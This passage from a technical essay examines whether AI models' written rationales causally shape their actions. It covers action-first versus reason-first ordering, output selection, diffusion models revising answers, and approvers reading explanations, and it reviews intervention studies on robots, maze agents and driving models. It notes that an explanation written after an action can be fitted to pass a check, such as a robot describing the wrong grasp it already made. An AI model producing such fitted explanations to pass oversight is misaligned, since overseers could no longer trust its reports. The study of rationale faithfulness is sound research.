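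Totals can hide changes in individual cases. For example, 60 extra refunds could mean that the agent switched from a replacement to a refund in 160 cases and from a refund to a replacement in 100. The experimenter should therefore compare each complaint across the conditions, and run it several times if the agent's choices vary. If the cut-off and full-rationale conditions use the same random draws, their tokens should match exactly up to the cut, apart from rare rounding differences in the hardware. Any other mismatch suggests that the experiment has a fault or that the rationale can affect the action.

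The condition without a request must contain nothing that calls for a reason. Deleting the instruction is not enough if the model can still see a schema with a required "reason" field. The experimenter should also turn off hidden reasoning, or at least record how much each condition produces, because the request may change the action by changing that reasoning. Testing several phrasings of the request, and a request of similar length for a summary, would show whether the effect depends on asking for reasons.

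When an agent takes many steps, cutting off the rationale also removes it from the agent's memory, so the experimenter should restore the same conversation and surroundings before each tested action.

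## Revising, selecting or holding back the action

Stopping a model before it writes its rationale leaves the action unchanged only if nothing would have used the finished text to revise, select or block the action. In some systems, a program selects one of several complete outputs, or a supervisor reads the explanation before allowing the action to run. A diffusion model can also revise its action while it is still generating the rationale that follows.

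### Choosing among whole outputs

Suppose an action-first agent is choosing between actions A and B, and a program considers the most likely rationale for each:

| | Probability of the action | Probability of the rationale, given the action | Probability of the whole output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.055 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.090 |

A program chooses A if it takes the more likely action and then has the model explain it, but B if it looks for the most likely whole output, action and rationale together. The model is the same in both cases, but in the second the rationale affects which action is chosen. If A's rationale had a probability of 0.20, A's whole output would score 0.110 and the second program would choose A instead.

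B can score higher without having better reasons. The agent might have ten equally likely ways to word its reasons for A and only five for B, which would give exactly these numbers. Longer rationales also tend to score lower, because each extra token multiplies the score by a number no greater than one. A program that doesn't correct for length will therefore favour actions with short explanations.

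Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, state that an explanation placed after a prediction does not influence it "since we use greedy inference". Greedy inference takes the most likely token at each position and never goes back. Ordinary sampling also fixes each token before computing the next, so the explanation cannot influence the prediction there either. It can under beam search, which keeps several partial outputs and compares their total probabilities, so an answer that leads after the first token can lose to another by the end of the sentence.

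Ye and Durrett also ran an experiment in which explanations given after the answers did affect which answer was chosen. They gave InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from before ChatGPT, short made-up passages with questions such as "Who hangs out with a student?" The model answered first and then explained, for example, that Danielle is a student and Mary hangs out with Danielle. A program went through the model's top five answers and chose the first one whose explanation made two statements that both appeared in the passage. Accuracy rose from 52.4% to 74.8%.

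The check worked because false explanations usually came with wrong answers. In 89.6% of cases, either the explanation was true and the answer correct, or the explanation was false and the answer wrong. Checking only whether the explanation supported the answer would have been much less useful, because 95.2% of explanations did, including many for wrong answers.

A system can also use an explanation to adjust an answer's score rather than reject the answer outright. For the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, Ye and Durrett fitted a small formula that combined the model's label probabilities with the share of the explanation's words that also appeared in the first sentence. With 128 labelled examples, this formula reached 68.5% accuracy, compared with 65.4% for one that used only the probabilities. The gain was modest, but the explanation's wording helped determine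 which label the system reported, even though the model had written its own label before the explanation.

### Checking a robot's movements against its plan

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, apply selection to a simulated robot. The robot writes a plan before it moves, so the plan can influence the movement in the ordinary reason-first way. But the movement doesn't always fit the plan. In one example, the robot writes that it needs to pick up the soup and then grasps the cream cheese. The researchers' method, SEAL, adds a check before the robot moves:

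1. The model writes a plan that ends with the next subtask.
2. It generates ten candidate sequences of movements, each lasting until it would next stop to write.
3. Ten copies of the simulator show where the candidates lead.
4. GPT-4o compares images of the starting scene and each predicted result with the subtask, and judges whether the candidate achieves it.
5. The robot carries out the first candidate that passes.

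With the largest training set, the check raised the success rate from 89% to 97% on familiar tasks and from 38% to 53% on new combinations of familiar skills. When the researchers changed the background and camera position, the check raised success from 25% to 45%. With the smallest training set, it didn't help on new combinations, where success was 18% without the check and 16% with it. The check can only choose among the movements that the model proposes, so it fails when all ten are bad.

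These results come from simulation, where the program can try each movement in a copy of the robot's world. A real robot would have to predict the effects of each movement another way, and its predictions would contain errors. Wu and colleagues also didn't have GPT-4o check the same candidates against the original instruction alone, so we can't tell how much of the gain depended on the written plan.

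The same check could use explanations that the robot writes after proposing each movement. The robot would propose ten movements, explain each one, and carry out the first whose predicted result matched its explanation. An explanation could not shape the movement it described, but it could determine whether the robot performed that movement.

A check that used explanations written after the robot proposed a movement would be easier to fool. The robot could propose grasping the cream cheese, then write "I am picking up the cream cheese", and the movement would pass even if the instruction asked for something else. SEAL avoids this because the robot writes its plan before it generates any candidate movements. A check that used later explanations would also need to compare them with the instruction, just as Ye and Durrett's program checked explanations against the passage.

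### Actions that change while the text forms

DiffusionGemma refines all the tokens in a block together, so text later in the block can influence an action that appears before it. In each pass, it computes probabilities for every position, keeps the tokens whose predictions are most certain and replaces the rest with new random tokens. It also feeds its probabilities into the next pass, so a possible token can influence that pass even if the model doesn't keep it.

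The model can still change a token it kept in an earlier pass. The process ends when the model is confident and its top choices are the same in two consecutive passes, usually after about 12 in total.

Besides the sum whose answer changed from −1 to −25, the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* describes a puzzle about a frog crossing a pond, in which the model's answer changed from "Yes" to "No" as the rest of its response formed.

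Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, followed a similar change pass by pass. They asked the model how many square numbers there are between 400 and 800, with the answer first and the reasoning second. At the third pass, the model was split between a one-digit and a two-digit answer, and by the fourth it favoured 9. Engels and colleagues count 9 as a mistake, although it would be correct if 400, itself a square, were included. Over the next three passes, the model worked out the square roots of the endpoints in the reasoning below the answer and changed the answer to 8.

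The model doesn't always revise a wrong answer. Engels and colleagues also saw it "lock in" an early answer before the reasoning had settled, and they suggest that it can correct itself only while it remains uncertain. They do not establish how often each outcome occurs.

A model may replace text that helped produce its final output, so someone who reads only that output would miss it. In another test, the model had to continue a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, but write "Gold" wherever the last digit was 3. It sometimes wrote the 3, used it to work out the following terms, and only then replaced it with "Gold".

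The printed order can also make a late rationale look early. *Answer First, Reason Later* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) studied LLaDA and Dream, diffusion models run so that they never changed a token once they had kept it. On competition mathematics problems, LLaDA-8B printed its reasoning above its answer, but with room for 512 tokens, it fixed the answer before the typical reasoning token in 73.9% of responses. In the median response, 77% of the reasoning tokens became final after the answer and so could not have changed it. With room for 1,024 tokens, the median share fell to 2%. A length setting can therefore determine whether the same model fixes most of its reasoning before or after its answer.

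The order is harder to establish in DiffusionGemma. Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) found in *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential* that the model tends to settle text from left to right, but only partly. It settles about 13 to 26 content tokens at a time, so a log often can't show which of two tokens came first. It can also reopen positions it had already settled.

### Testing whether the rationale changed the answer

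If DiffusionGemma's answer changes after its reasoning settles, the reasoning may have caused the change. But the model also processes the question again in every pass and carries its earlier probabilities forward, so it might have improved the answer without using the reasoning. An experimenter has to intervene to distinguish between these explanations.

Yeom and colleagues did this with arithmetic problems that had four answer options. They reserved one position for the answer's letter and prevented the model from filling it until about halfway through. For comparison, they instead delayed a reasoning token that would normally have settled at about the same time as the answer. These are the accuracies, in per cent:

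| | No delay | Reasoning token delayed | Answer delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 86.7 | 87.5 | 90.0 |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 87.5 | 88.4 | 90.6 |
| Dream-7B | 55.3 | 55.8 | 69.7 |

Delaying the answer helped more than delaying a reasoning token in all three models. LLaDA carries only its visible tokens from one pass to the next, so a delayed answer can differ from an early one only because the text around it has changed. This is strong evidence that the text affected some answers, though it doesn't show which words mattered. The effect may be smaller in ordinary use. With a reserved position, LLaDA-8B normally fixed its answer 2% of the way through the process, compared with 23% on the competition problems, so delaying it could correct more.

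An experiment by Yu and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They made LLaDA settle its tokens from left to right, which fixes the answer early when it comes before the reasoning. With the answer first, accuracy fell from 57.3% to 47.2%. Part of that fall probably has another cause, since the restriction also lowered accuracy from 69.0% to 64.0% when the reasoning came first.

To test whether a particular rationale shaped DiffusionGemma's answer, an experimenter would have to change the reasoning partway through. In the example with square numbers, they could save the model's state while its leading answer was still 9, then replace the reasoning with text about the squares between 400 and 1,000. If the answer moved towards 11, and rewording the original reasoning still led to 8, the reasoning would be a cause of the answer.

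The experimenter would also have to replace the probabilities the model carries forward for those positions, because they still contain the old reasoning. The new text would need to stay fixed for several passes, or the model might overwrite it. Engels and colleagues list swapping internal states between passes as an open problem.

### Reading the explanation before the action runs

An explanation that comes too late to affect a proposed action can still affect whether the system carries it out. Suppose the online shop's agent proposes a refund and then writes "The mug arrived broken." A manager has to approve the refund before any money moves. With a for the proposal, r for the explanation and e for the manager's decision, the process is

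p(a | x) · p(r | x, a) · p(e | x, a, r).

If the explanation had been "The customer sounded annoyed", the agent would still have proposed the refund, but the manager might have refused it. The explanation can therefore be a cause of the refund without being a cause of the proposal. The same is true if the approver is a program or another model.

A delay before execution lets the explanation affect the action only if someone or something reads it in that time and can stop the action. If the software issues the refund as soon as the tool call is complete, an explanation that follows is too late, even if a screen later shows the two together. The explanation also has no effect if the manager sees only the order number and the amount. When the manager refuses a refund and the agent tries again, the old explanation may still be in its context and influence the new proposal.

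The system can also withhold its answer. Ye and Durrett describe a setting where the model declines to answer when its confidence score is low. They calculated the score from the answer's probability and the overlap between the explanation's words and the source text. Including the overlap made the score better at separating right answers from wrong ones. In their main test the explanation came before the answer, but they report that the method also works when the explanation comes after.

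The final record may be identical in all these cases, with a refund followed by a sentence about a broken mug. To find out whether the sentence could have mattered, an auditor needs more detailed logs:

| How later text could act | What the logs should contain | What suggests that it mattered |
|---|---|---|
| A program scores whole outputs | Every candidate, the separate probabilities of its action and rationale, and the scoring rule | A different candidate wins when the score leaves out the rationale |
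| A program checks each candidate | All candidates, including rejected ones, and the result of each check | The program rejected an earlier candidate because of its text |
| A diffusion model revises its output | The tokens and probabilities at every pass, and where each block ends | The action changed after the rationale took shape |
| Someone approves the action | What the approver saw, and when the proposal, explanation, decision and execution each happened | The approver refused a proposal after reading its explanation |

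Many systems log only the actions they carry out. A log of refunds, for example, would omit those that a manager refused, which are the cases most likely to show that an explanation made a difference. Even a refusal doesn't prove that the explanation mattered, because the manager may have objected to the amount. Asking managers to judge the same proposal with different explanations would show how much the explanation affects their decisions.

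## Comparing action-first with reason-first versions

An experimenter can also test the effect of the order directly by comparing what reason-first and action-first versions of the same system do. A third version that writes no rationale gives a baseline for both. The versions need the same base model, training examples, rationales and decoding (the rule for picking each token), or the result will mix the effect of the order with the effects of other differences.

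### What each difference can show

| Comparison | What differs | What the difference includes |
|---|---|---|
| Action-first and no rationale | Training on the text, the request for it, and the output format | Effects that need no text before the action |
| Reason-first and action-first | Whether the text exists when the model acts, and what the model learned to act on | The effect of the order, including any effect of reading the text |
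| Reason-first and no rationale | All of these | The overall gain or loss from writing reasons first |

The middle comparison is the most useful for causal questions, but it doesn't isolate the effect of reading the rationale. A reason-first model writes its rationale from the input alone, while an action-first model writes it to fit an action it has already chosen. So the rationales usually differ in content as well as position.

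An experimenter can swap the order of action and reasons in two ways. In a prompt-only swap, the experimenter keeps the model's weights and changes the instruction or the order of the fields. This tests whether an existing model would act differently if the order were reversed. In a retrained swap, the experimenter trains a separate model for each order, which tests whether a system built the other way would act differently. The two tests can give different results. A model trained only to reason first may do badly when told to act first, simply because the format is new to it.

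In both cases the experimenter has to check the raw output, because models don't always follow the order they are given. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) found that six models still tended to write reasoning before the answer when their reasoning mode was switched off, especially on open-ended questions. Training may not enforce the order either. In *Rule-Based Reinforcement Learning for Document Image Classification with Vision Language Models* (2025), a model meant to reason first sometimes gave its answer first, even after the researchers added a strict reward for the right format.

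The version without a rationale can also be misleading, because part of a model's score can come from what it learned about reasoning even when it writes no reasons. *Thinking Leakage* (2026) studied models that can run with or without visible reasoning, and trained them in the mode without it. Their internal states drifted towards the reasoning mode. Reversing that drift in nine models that had improved removed 42% to 79% of the improvement.

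### Three orders of training for an indoor navigator

The indoor navigation agent in Aux-Think provides a retrained swap. Wang and colleagues started each version from the same model, NVILA-lite 8B, which has about eight billion weights. They trained it on the same 320,000 annotated steps and tested it in simulated buildings that were not in the training data. With x for the instruction and images, a for the correct move and r for the rationale, the loss for one step was:

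- No rationale: −log p(a | x)
- Reason-first: −log p(r | x) − log p(a | x, r)
- Action-first: −log p(a | x) − log p(r | x, a)
- Separate tasks: −log p(a | x) in one example and −log p(r | x) in another, with a different prompt for each

The last version is the researchers' own proposal. It learns to write reasoning but outputs only the move when it navigates.

| Version | Reached the goal | Came near the goal at some point | Time per step |
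|---|---|---|---|
| No rationale | 35.1% | 43.7% | 1.25 s |
| Reason-first | 11.4% | 19.3% | 30.62 s |
| Action-first | 29.0% | 35.1% | 28.97 s |
| Separate tasks | 41.3% | 47.6% | 1.25 s |

The reason-first agent did 23.7 points worse than the agent with no rationale. The action-first agent did 6.1 points worse than the agent with no rationale, even though it had no text to read before it acted. The reason-first agent therefore did 17.6 points worse than the action-first agent.

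Much of the 17.6-point gap plausibly arises because the reason-first agent reads its own bad reasoning before it acts. The model that wrote the training rationales was told the correct move, so its reasoning nearly always led to that move. The agent has to write its own reasoning without knowing the correct move, often in places unlike those on the expert's routes. Wang and colleagues attribute the reason-first agent's failures to errors in this reasoning.

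The action-first agent's time per step is avoidable, since a program could carry out the move before the agent writes its explanation.

### Why the action-first agent lost 6.1 points

Wang and colleagues suggest that having to explain a move alters the model's hidden states and harms the decision. They also describe a case where the action-first agent moves the wrong way and then writes that there is "no obvious door or archway". They attribute the move to this faulty reasoning.

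When the agent's weights are fixed, an explanation written after a move cannot shape the agent's actions, because the agent has already chosen that move and doesn't read the explanation at the next step.

The loss must therefore come from training, the output format (including the prompt that goes with it) or chance.

Chance seems the least likely explanation. Wang and colleagues don't report repeating any training runs, but they did train related versions. Two more action-first agents, trained with less weight on the explanation, reached the goal on 30.8% and 29.3% of routes. Four more agents without rationales, which learned to predict between two and five moves at a time, scored between 35.8% and 41.4%. All three action-first agents did worse than all five agents without rationales. Predicting several moves may itself help, so these aren't exact repeats, but they make it hard to dismiss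 the 35.1% as one lucky run.

The two extra action-first agents are evidence against another possible explanation, that learning to write rationales interfered with learning to navigate. This could happen because most of the rationales are 200 to 300 words long, while a move takes only a few tokens, so the rationale supplies most of the terms in the loss. One of the extra agents was trained with the rationale at a tenth of its normal weight, and the other at a hundredth. At a hundredth, 300 tokens of explanation count for about as much as three tokens of a move, yet success stayed near 29%. If the size of the rationale's loss were the main problem, we would have expected success to rise back towards 35%.

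The agent trained on separate tasks also learned to write these rationales, and it navigated better than the agent with no rationale. *TacitVLA* likewise found a benefit from learning to write reasoning. So learning to write rationales doesn't have to harm an agent's actions, though learning to write them in the same output as the action might.

This leaves the output format as a serious possible explanation. The action-first agent puts its move and reasoning inside tags, and a program has to find the move in several hundred words of output. Wang and colleagues don't report how often the program failed to do so. Even rare failures could matter, because they add up along a route. If a route takes 50 moves and a single bad move ruins it, an agent that gets 97.9% of its moves right would complete about 35% of routes, and one that gets 97.6% right would complete about 30%.

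A few more runs would separate these explanations:

| Further run | How to read the result |
|---|---|
| Train each version several times with different random seeds | If scores for the same version vary by around six points, chance could explain the loss |
| Stop the action-first agent once its move is complete | Success should stay the same, and a rise would suggest a fault in how the program reads or reuses the text |
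| Ask the trained action-first agent for a move only, using the no-rationale prompt and format | A rise towards 35% would suggest the prompt or format, and no change would suggest the weights |
| Retrain in the action-first format with the rationale's weight set to zero | A score near 35% would mean that learning the text did the harm, and a score near 29% would suggest the format |

The last run would be especially informative because only the prompt and tags would differ from the version without a rationale. With a weight of zero, the action-first loss becomes −log p(a | x), the same as the loss without a rationale. The text could no longer change the model's weights, because it would add nothing to the loss and the move comes before it.

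It would also help to give the trained agents the same recorded images and compare their moves one step at a time. On a full route, one different move changes what the agent sees afterwards, so a difference in success doesn't show where the agents first chose different moves.

### Answering before reasoning in reinforcement learning

The navigation agents learned by copying rationales that another model had written. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *To Think or Not To Think*, tested the order of reasoning and answer with reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its own responses. They trained Qwen2-VL models with two and seven billion weights on questions about images. The model wrote several responses to each question, and training made the higher-scoring ones more probable. Each response received one point for a correct answer and one for the right format, but none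 for the reasoning itself.

The action-first version, called Think-After-Answer, had to give its answer and then "a brief reasoning process". The researchers designed it to test their idea that reasoning before the answer can slow learning. These are the accuracies in per cent:

| Model and test | Reason-first | Action-first | No rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, spatial questions (CVBench) | 70.36 | 73.65 | 76.76 |
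| 2B, visual puzzles (PuzzleVQA) | 52.50 | 64.70 | 70.85 |
| 2B, mathematics (MathVista) | 44.90 | 48.50 | 48.80 |
| 7B, spatial questions (CVBench) | 80.36 | 81.61 | 80.67 |
| 7B, visual puzzles (PuzzleVQA) | 66.60 | 80.45 | 80.65 |
| 7B, mathematics (MathVista) | 64.60 | 62.00 | 59.10 |

On spatial questions and puzzles, both models did better when the reasoning came after the answer, and the action-first versions also learned faster, which supports the researchers' idea for those tasks. On MathVista, the larger model did best when it reasoned first, as expected if it needed to work through the calculations. When it explained its answers only afterwards, it still scored 2.9 points higher than the no-rationale version, so that gain must have come from training, the prompt or chance.

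The versions differed in more than whether and where the model gave its reasons. The reason-first prompt didn't ask for brief reasoning, so the length of the reasoning may have changed along with its position. The no-rationale version also used a different reward, which gave no points for format and gave a point only if the whole output exactly matched the correct answer.

Li and colleagues also ran the trained reason-first models with an empty reasoning block, so that they answered without writing any reasoning. This separates the effect of writing the text from the effect of having trained with it:

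| Model and test | Trained and run with reasoning | Trained with reasoning, run without | Trained and run without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, PuzzleVQA | 52.50 | 62.90 | 70.85 |
| 7B, PuzzleVQA | 66.60 | 76.85 | 80.65 |
| 7B, CVBench | 80.36 | 81.62 | 80.67 |
| 7B, MathVista | 64.60 | 61.20 | 59.10 |

On the puzzles, the version of the smaller model trained and run with reasoning scored 18.35 points lower than the version trained and run without it. Leaving out the reasoning text, with the weights unchanged, recovered 10.40 of those points. The other 7.95 reflect differences in training, including the different reward. Someone who had compared only the two retrained models might have blamed the whole loss on bad reasoning when answering.

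On MathVista, the larger model scored 3.4 points lower without the text, but still scored higher than the version that had never trained with reasoning.

### Asking one model for both orders

Changing only the prompt allows both versions to be compared on the same model weights. Ye and Durrett made an early comparison of this kind in 2022, using prompts with worked examples. On their made-up passages, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 scored 72.0% with no explanations, 81.1% with explanations after the answers and 86.9% with explanations before them. The rise from 72.0% to 81.1% shows the influence of the examples, because the model wrote its own explanation too late to affect its answer. The model is long out of date, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

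A more recent study from the German research centre DFKI, *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions*, used the same method on questions about images. It tested two seven-billion-weight models, Qwen-2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.5, with prompts that differed only in the order of the "answer" and "rationale" fields. The researchers scored the answers and also measured consistency, the share of questions on which a model gave the same answer in both orders.

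One task was to decide whether an image supports a sentence, contradicts it or does neither. These are the results for Qwen before any further training, with F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms:

| Correct label | Reason-first F1 | Action-first F1 | Same answer in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports | 81.3 | 81.7 | 83.9% |
| Neither | 55.1 | 54.1 | 70.3% |
| Contradicts | 79.2 | 52.1 | 58.1% |

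For images that support the sentence, the order of the answer and the reasons changed about one answer in six but hardly changed the score, because the changes nearly cancelled out. *Think or Not?* (2025) also counted changes in individual answers, for a model on an agent task. It found that 52.1% of answers were correct with or without written reasoning, and another 14.5% were correct only without it.

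Breaking down the results can also show an effect of order that the average hides. In another DFKI test, Qwen had to match a caption to one of two images. When the first image was correct, it scored 71.5% reason-first and 42.5% action-first. When the second was correct, it scored 55.5% reason-first and 82.5% action-first. The averages were close, at 63.5% reason-first and 62.5% action-first. If every response named one of the images, Qwen chose the second one about 42% of the time when it reasoned first and 70% when it answered first. The order mostly changed which position Qwen favored and had little effect on how well it matched captions to images.

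Some differences in the untrained models may arise because the reason-first outputs were harder to parse. Qwen, for instance, sometimes replied that none of the options was right. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on both orders together, using the same rationales for each. This design suits a comparison that changes only the prompt, because the model has practised both formats and a single set of weights produces both outputs. On the contradiction cases, Qwen's scores rose to 87.4 reason-first and 88.4 action-first, and the two orders gave the same answer 93.5% of the time. So answering before explaining did not inevitably produce the original 27-point gap.

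If a rationale given before the answer helps to produce that answer, removing it should change some answers. A model that ignores its rationale would give the same answer whether it stated its reasons first or last. LLaVA is an extreme example. Its consistency was 98.7% because it nearly always chose the first image, and when the second image was correct, it was right only 0.8% of the time, whichever came first, the answer or the reasons. For causal faithfulness, the researchers therefore have the inference backwards when they treat high consistency as a sign that explanations reflect the model's reasoning, and large differences as a sign that explanations are not causally grounded in its decisions. Checking whether an explanation is accurate requires a separate test.

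### What a gain from reasoning first leaves open

Suppose the online shop's agent picks the right remedy for 85% of complaints when it writes its reason first and 80% when it writes it afterwards. Suppose also that the experimenter used the same weights for both versions, checked in the raw output that the reason and the action came in the intended order, and ran enough complaints to rule out chance. The agent may act better because of what its reasons say, but this result alone doesn't show that.

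The extra tokens could produce the same gain even if their meaning played no part. Each token the model writes gives it another pass through its layers, and the model can use the numbers stored at that position when it chooses the action. A reason-first agent that writes 60 tokens gets 60 more passes before it chooses, and some of that computation could help with the choice. Putting the action later may also make the agent less likely to fall back on a habit, such as choosing the option listed first.

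Swapping the order by retraining leaves even more possible explanations for any difference between the versions, because the reason-first model has different weights and may process the complaint itself differently.

Finding no difference in performance between the two versions is equally hard to interpret. The reasons might have no effect, or they might correct some actions and spoil as many others. Even if many actions change, the comparison doesn't identify which reasons were responsible, because switching versions changes the whole arrangement at once.

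To test whether the content of the reason mattered, the experimenter has to keep the agent reason-first and change only the reason's text. If "The mug arrived broken" becomes "The customer dropped the mug" and the agent still issues the refund, the original sentence probably didn't decide the outcome, even if agents that reason first do better on average.

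## Removing or replacing the reasoning text

An experimenter can leave a system exactly as it is and change only the text of its rationale. If the action then changes, and nothing else did, the rationale is causally upstream of it. The test has four steps:

1. Fix the input, the weights, the settings and, where possible, the random draws.
2. Delete, corrupt or replace the rationale in the place where the system writes it.
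3. Recompute everything that comes after the changed text, including any internal states the software has saved.
4. Compare the probabilities of the possible actions under the two texts.

The kind of change determines what a different action would mean:

| Change to the rationale | What a different action would suggest |
|---|---|
| Delete it | The words mattered, or the extra computation that came with writing them |
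| Replace it with random words of the same length | The content mattered, or the odd text disrupted the model |
| Replace it with a sensible reason for another action | The action depends on what the reasons say |
| Reword it without changing its meaning | The action depends on the wording |
| Take it out and put it back unchanged | The procedure itself affects the action |

Putting the text back unchanged and rewording it are both controls, since neither alters the reasons. A replacement counts as evidence that the reasons matter only if it changes the action more than these controls do.

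### Measuring how much the action changed

A common measure is the total variation distance. If p(a) is the probability of action a under the original text and q(a) its probability under the new text, the distance is

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(a) − q(a)|,

where the sum covers every possible action. It is 0 if the two texts give identical probabilities and 1 if they never lead to the same action.

Suppose the online shop's agent writes its reason before it acts, and an experimenter changes "The mug arrived broken" to "The customer dropped the mug":

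| Action | Original reason | New reason | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue a refund | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Send a replacement | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Do neither | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

The differences add up to 0.70, so the distance is 0.35. No action or group of actions gained or lost more than 0.35 in probability.

If the model writes its action as a token, the experimenter can often read these probabilities directly. Otherwise the experimenter must estimate them from repeated runs, and chance will produce a distance even when the text has no effect. For example, if an agent issues refunds 70% of the time and replacements otherwise, two batches of 100 runs will typically differ by about 0.05. Comparing two batches that both use the original text shows how much of the measured distance is noise.

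For robots and vehicles, experimenters usually measure how far apart two movements or planned paths are, for instance in centimetres.

### When the action comes first

In an action-first system, changing the rationale cannot change the probabilities of the action it explains, so the distance is zero by construction. Running the test on such a system checks whether the system works as its developers describe, but reveals nothing new about the model's reasons.

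In this test, the experimenter lets the agent choose its action, changes the rationale as soon as it appears, and lets the rest of the system continue. If a different action goes through, the rationale must have affected it by a route that the system's description left out, such as selection among several outputs, approval by someone who reads the text, or revision while the model writes. If only the next action changes, the text has probably entered the agent's memory. If the action changes even when the experimenter puts the original text back, the likely cause is a software fault, such as fresh random draws.

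The experimenter can also create a false positive by pasting the new rationale into the prompt and asking for the action again. This turns an action-first system into a reason-first one, because the model now reads the rationale before it acts. A large distance would show how the model responds to a rationale it reads first, which never happens in normal use.

### A robot that acts on its reasoning text

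Reason-first systems can give any result between 0 and 1. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) found a large effect in a simulated robot arm. The arm runs on DeepThinkVLA, a model with 2.9 billion weights that Yin, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe in a paper of the same name. Before each set of ten movements, the model writes a short text about the scene and what to do next. It then computes the movements from the camera image, the instruction and that text.

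The robot had ten tasks in one scene, such as turning on the stove or putting the bowl on a plate. The objects were the same for every task, so the image did not show which task the robot had to do. To create a conflict, the researchers replaced the names of objects with other names. "Turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box". They ran 600 attempts in each of four conditions:

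| Instruction | Reasoning text | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | What the model writes from the correct instruction | 97.3% |
| Correct | The same kind of text, with objects swapped | 76.5% |
| Objects swapped | What the model writes from the swapped instruction | 11.5% |
| Objects swapped | What the model writes from the correct instruction | 59.3% |

When the robot was given the wrong instruction, supplying the correct reasoning text raised its success rate by 47.8 percentage points. The rate rose on all ten tasks, by between 10.0 and 86.7 points. When the robot computed its movements, the right goal appeared only in the reasoning text, so the increase is strong evidence that the movements depended on the text's content.

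The model seems to use the instruction directly as well as the reasoning text. Swapping the instruction had lowered the robot's success rate by 85.8 points, and supplying the correct reasoning text recovered only 56% of that loss. Before running this condition, Trinh and colleagues had predicted that the correct text would bring the robot within 5 to 15 points of its normal success rate, but it ended 38.0 points short. The conflict between the instruction and the reasoning text may also have contributed to the shortfall by disrupting the model.

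Robot models differ in how much the reasoning text influences their actions relative to the instruction. Trinh and colleagues describe an earlier study in which a model called GraspVLA received reasoning text that did not match its instruction. The model completed the task described in the reasoning text in 94.2% of trials and never completed the task in the instruction.

### Reasoning moved from one decision to another

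The same kind of test works on agents that choose from a few actions. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the language model gpt-oss-20b move through a small maze to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. At each step the model received a text map, wrote out its reasoning and moved up, down, left or right.

The researchers took the prompt from one decision and added the start of the reasoning from another decision that had ended in a different move. They kept about the first 10%, 50% or 90% of the borrowed reasoning, made the model choose immediately, and recorded the probability of each of the four moves. Over 396 mismatched cases, the move that went with the borrowed reasoning had an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, depending on the cut, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for the move the model had originally made from that prompt.

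The prompt still had some influence. At the latest cut, the model's top choice matched the borrowed reasoning in 68.9% of mismatched cases, compared with 98.5% of control cases, where the prompt and the reasoning favoured the same move.

The earliest cut is weaker evidence than the later ones because the mismatched cases may not be typical. In ordinary runs, the model's eventual move had an average probability of only 0.35 during the first tenth of the reasoning, yet a similar amount of borrowed reasoning gave its move a probability of about 0.6.

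Borrowed reasoning can also give the model false information about the world. Much of the model's early reasoning restates the map and works out where the agent is. If the borrowed text places the agent below the key when the prompt places it to the left of it, the model may follow the text and move up. The text would then help cause the move by changing the model's information about the agent's position, rather than how the model weighs that information.

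Okcu and colleagues also made a much smaller change. They interrupted the reasoning at 240 points and added a sentence stating that the model's second choice was the correct move. They then looked at the 201 cases where that second choice was not the move the model had eventually made:

| Probability of the eventual move before the change | Cases where the model switched to the named move |
|---|---|
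| Below 0.70 | 100% |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90.0% |
| 0.95 or more | 62.5% |

A similar sentence that named no move changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases, so the interruption explains little of the effect. But the sentence that did name a move gave the model an answer without a reason, so the model may have just repeated the last direction it read. Changing a fact in the reasoning, such as the position of the door, would better test whether the model follows an argument.

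### Stopping the reasoning early

Another option is to keep the original words but cut the reasoning off partway. In Fast ECoT, Duan and colleagues compare the action the model produces after part of its reasoning with the one it produces after all of it. A large difference means the action depended on the missing part.

Suppose a robot arm's reasoning has several parts, such as a plan, a subtask and a rough movement. An experimenter can calculate how far the action chosen after each part is from the action chosen after all of them. If the arm's target is 6 centimetres from the final target after the plan, 2 centimetres after the subtask and 0 after the rough movement, then the subtask and the rough movement both changed where the arm goes.

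A distance of zero when the reasoning stops after the plan could mean that the plan had already settled the movement, or that the model ignores all of its reasoning and uses the camera image. Removing the plan as well would help distinguish these explanations. Stopping early also reduces computation before the action, so a change in the action may not come from the meaning of the missing words. Replacing the missing part with neutral text of the same length would keep the computation about the same.

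### Contradictory reasons that left a car's path unchanged

In some reason-first models, even drastic changes to the reasoning text have almost no effect on the action. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested two driving models, OpenREAD and Alpamayo-1.5, and two general-purpose models that can plan a path from images. It used one scene, in which a car accelerates straight ahead through a green light.

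The researchers replaced each model's reasoning with five texts that called for different behaviour. One described a pedestrian approaching the crossing, and another said the light had turned red and the car must brake at once. The others called for accelerating, turning left and turning right. A model that acted on these texts would have planned five clearly different paths. But each of the four models planned nearly the same path for all five texts when it also had the camera images and the record of the car's recent motion.

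They then hid the other inputs:

| Inputs besides the replaced text | OpenREAD | Alpamayo-1.5 | The two general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images and recent motion | No effect of text | No effect of text | No effect of text |
| Images only | No effect of text | No effect of text | No effect of text |
| Recent motion only | Some effect | No effect of text | Unusable paths |
| Neither | Clear effect | No effect of text | Unusable paths |

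This is a good demonstration that contradictory reasons can leave an action unchanged, but it covers a single scene, and the table contains the researchers' descriptions rather than measured distances. It can't show how often these models ignore their reasoning in ordinary driving.

### Why a null result does not show parallel generation

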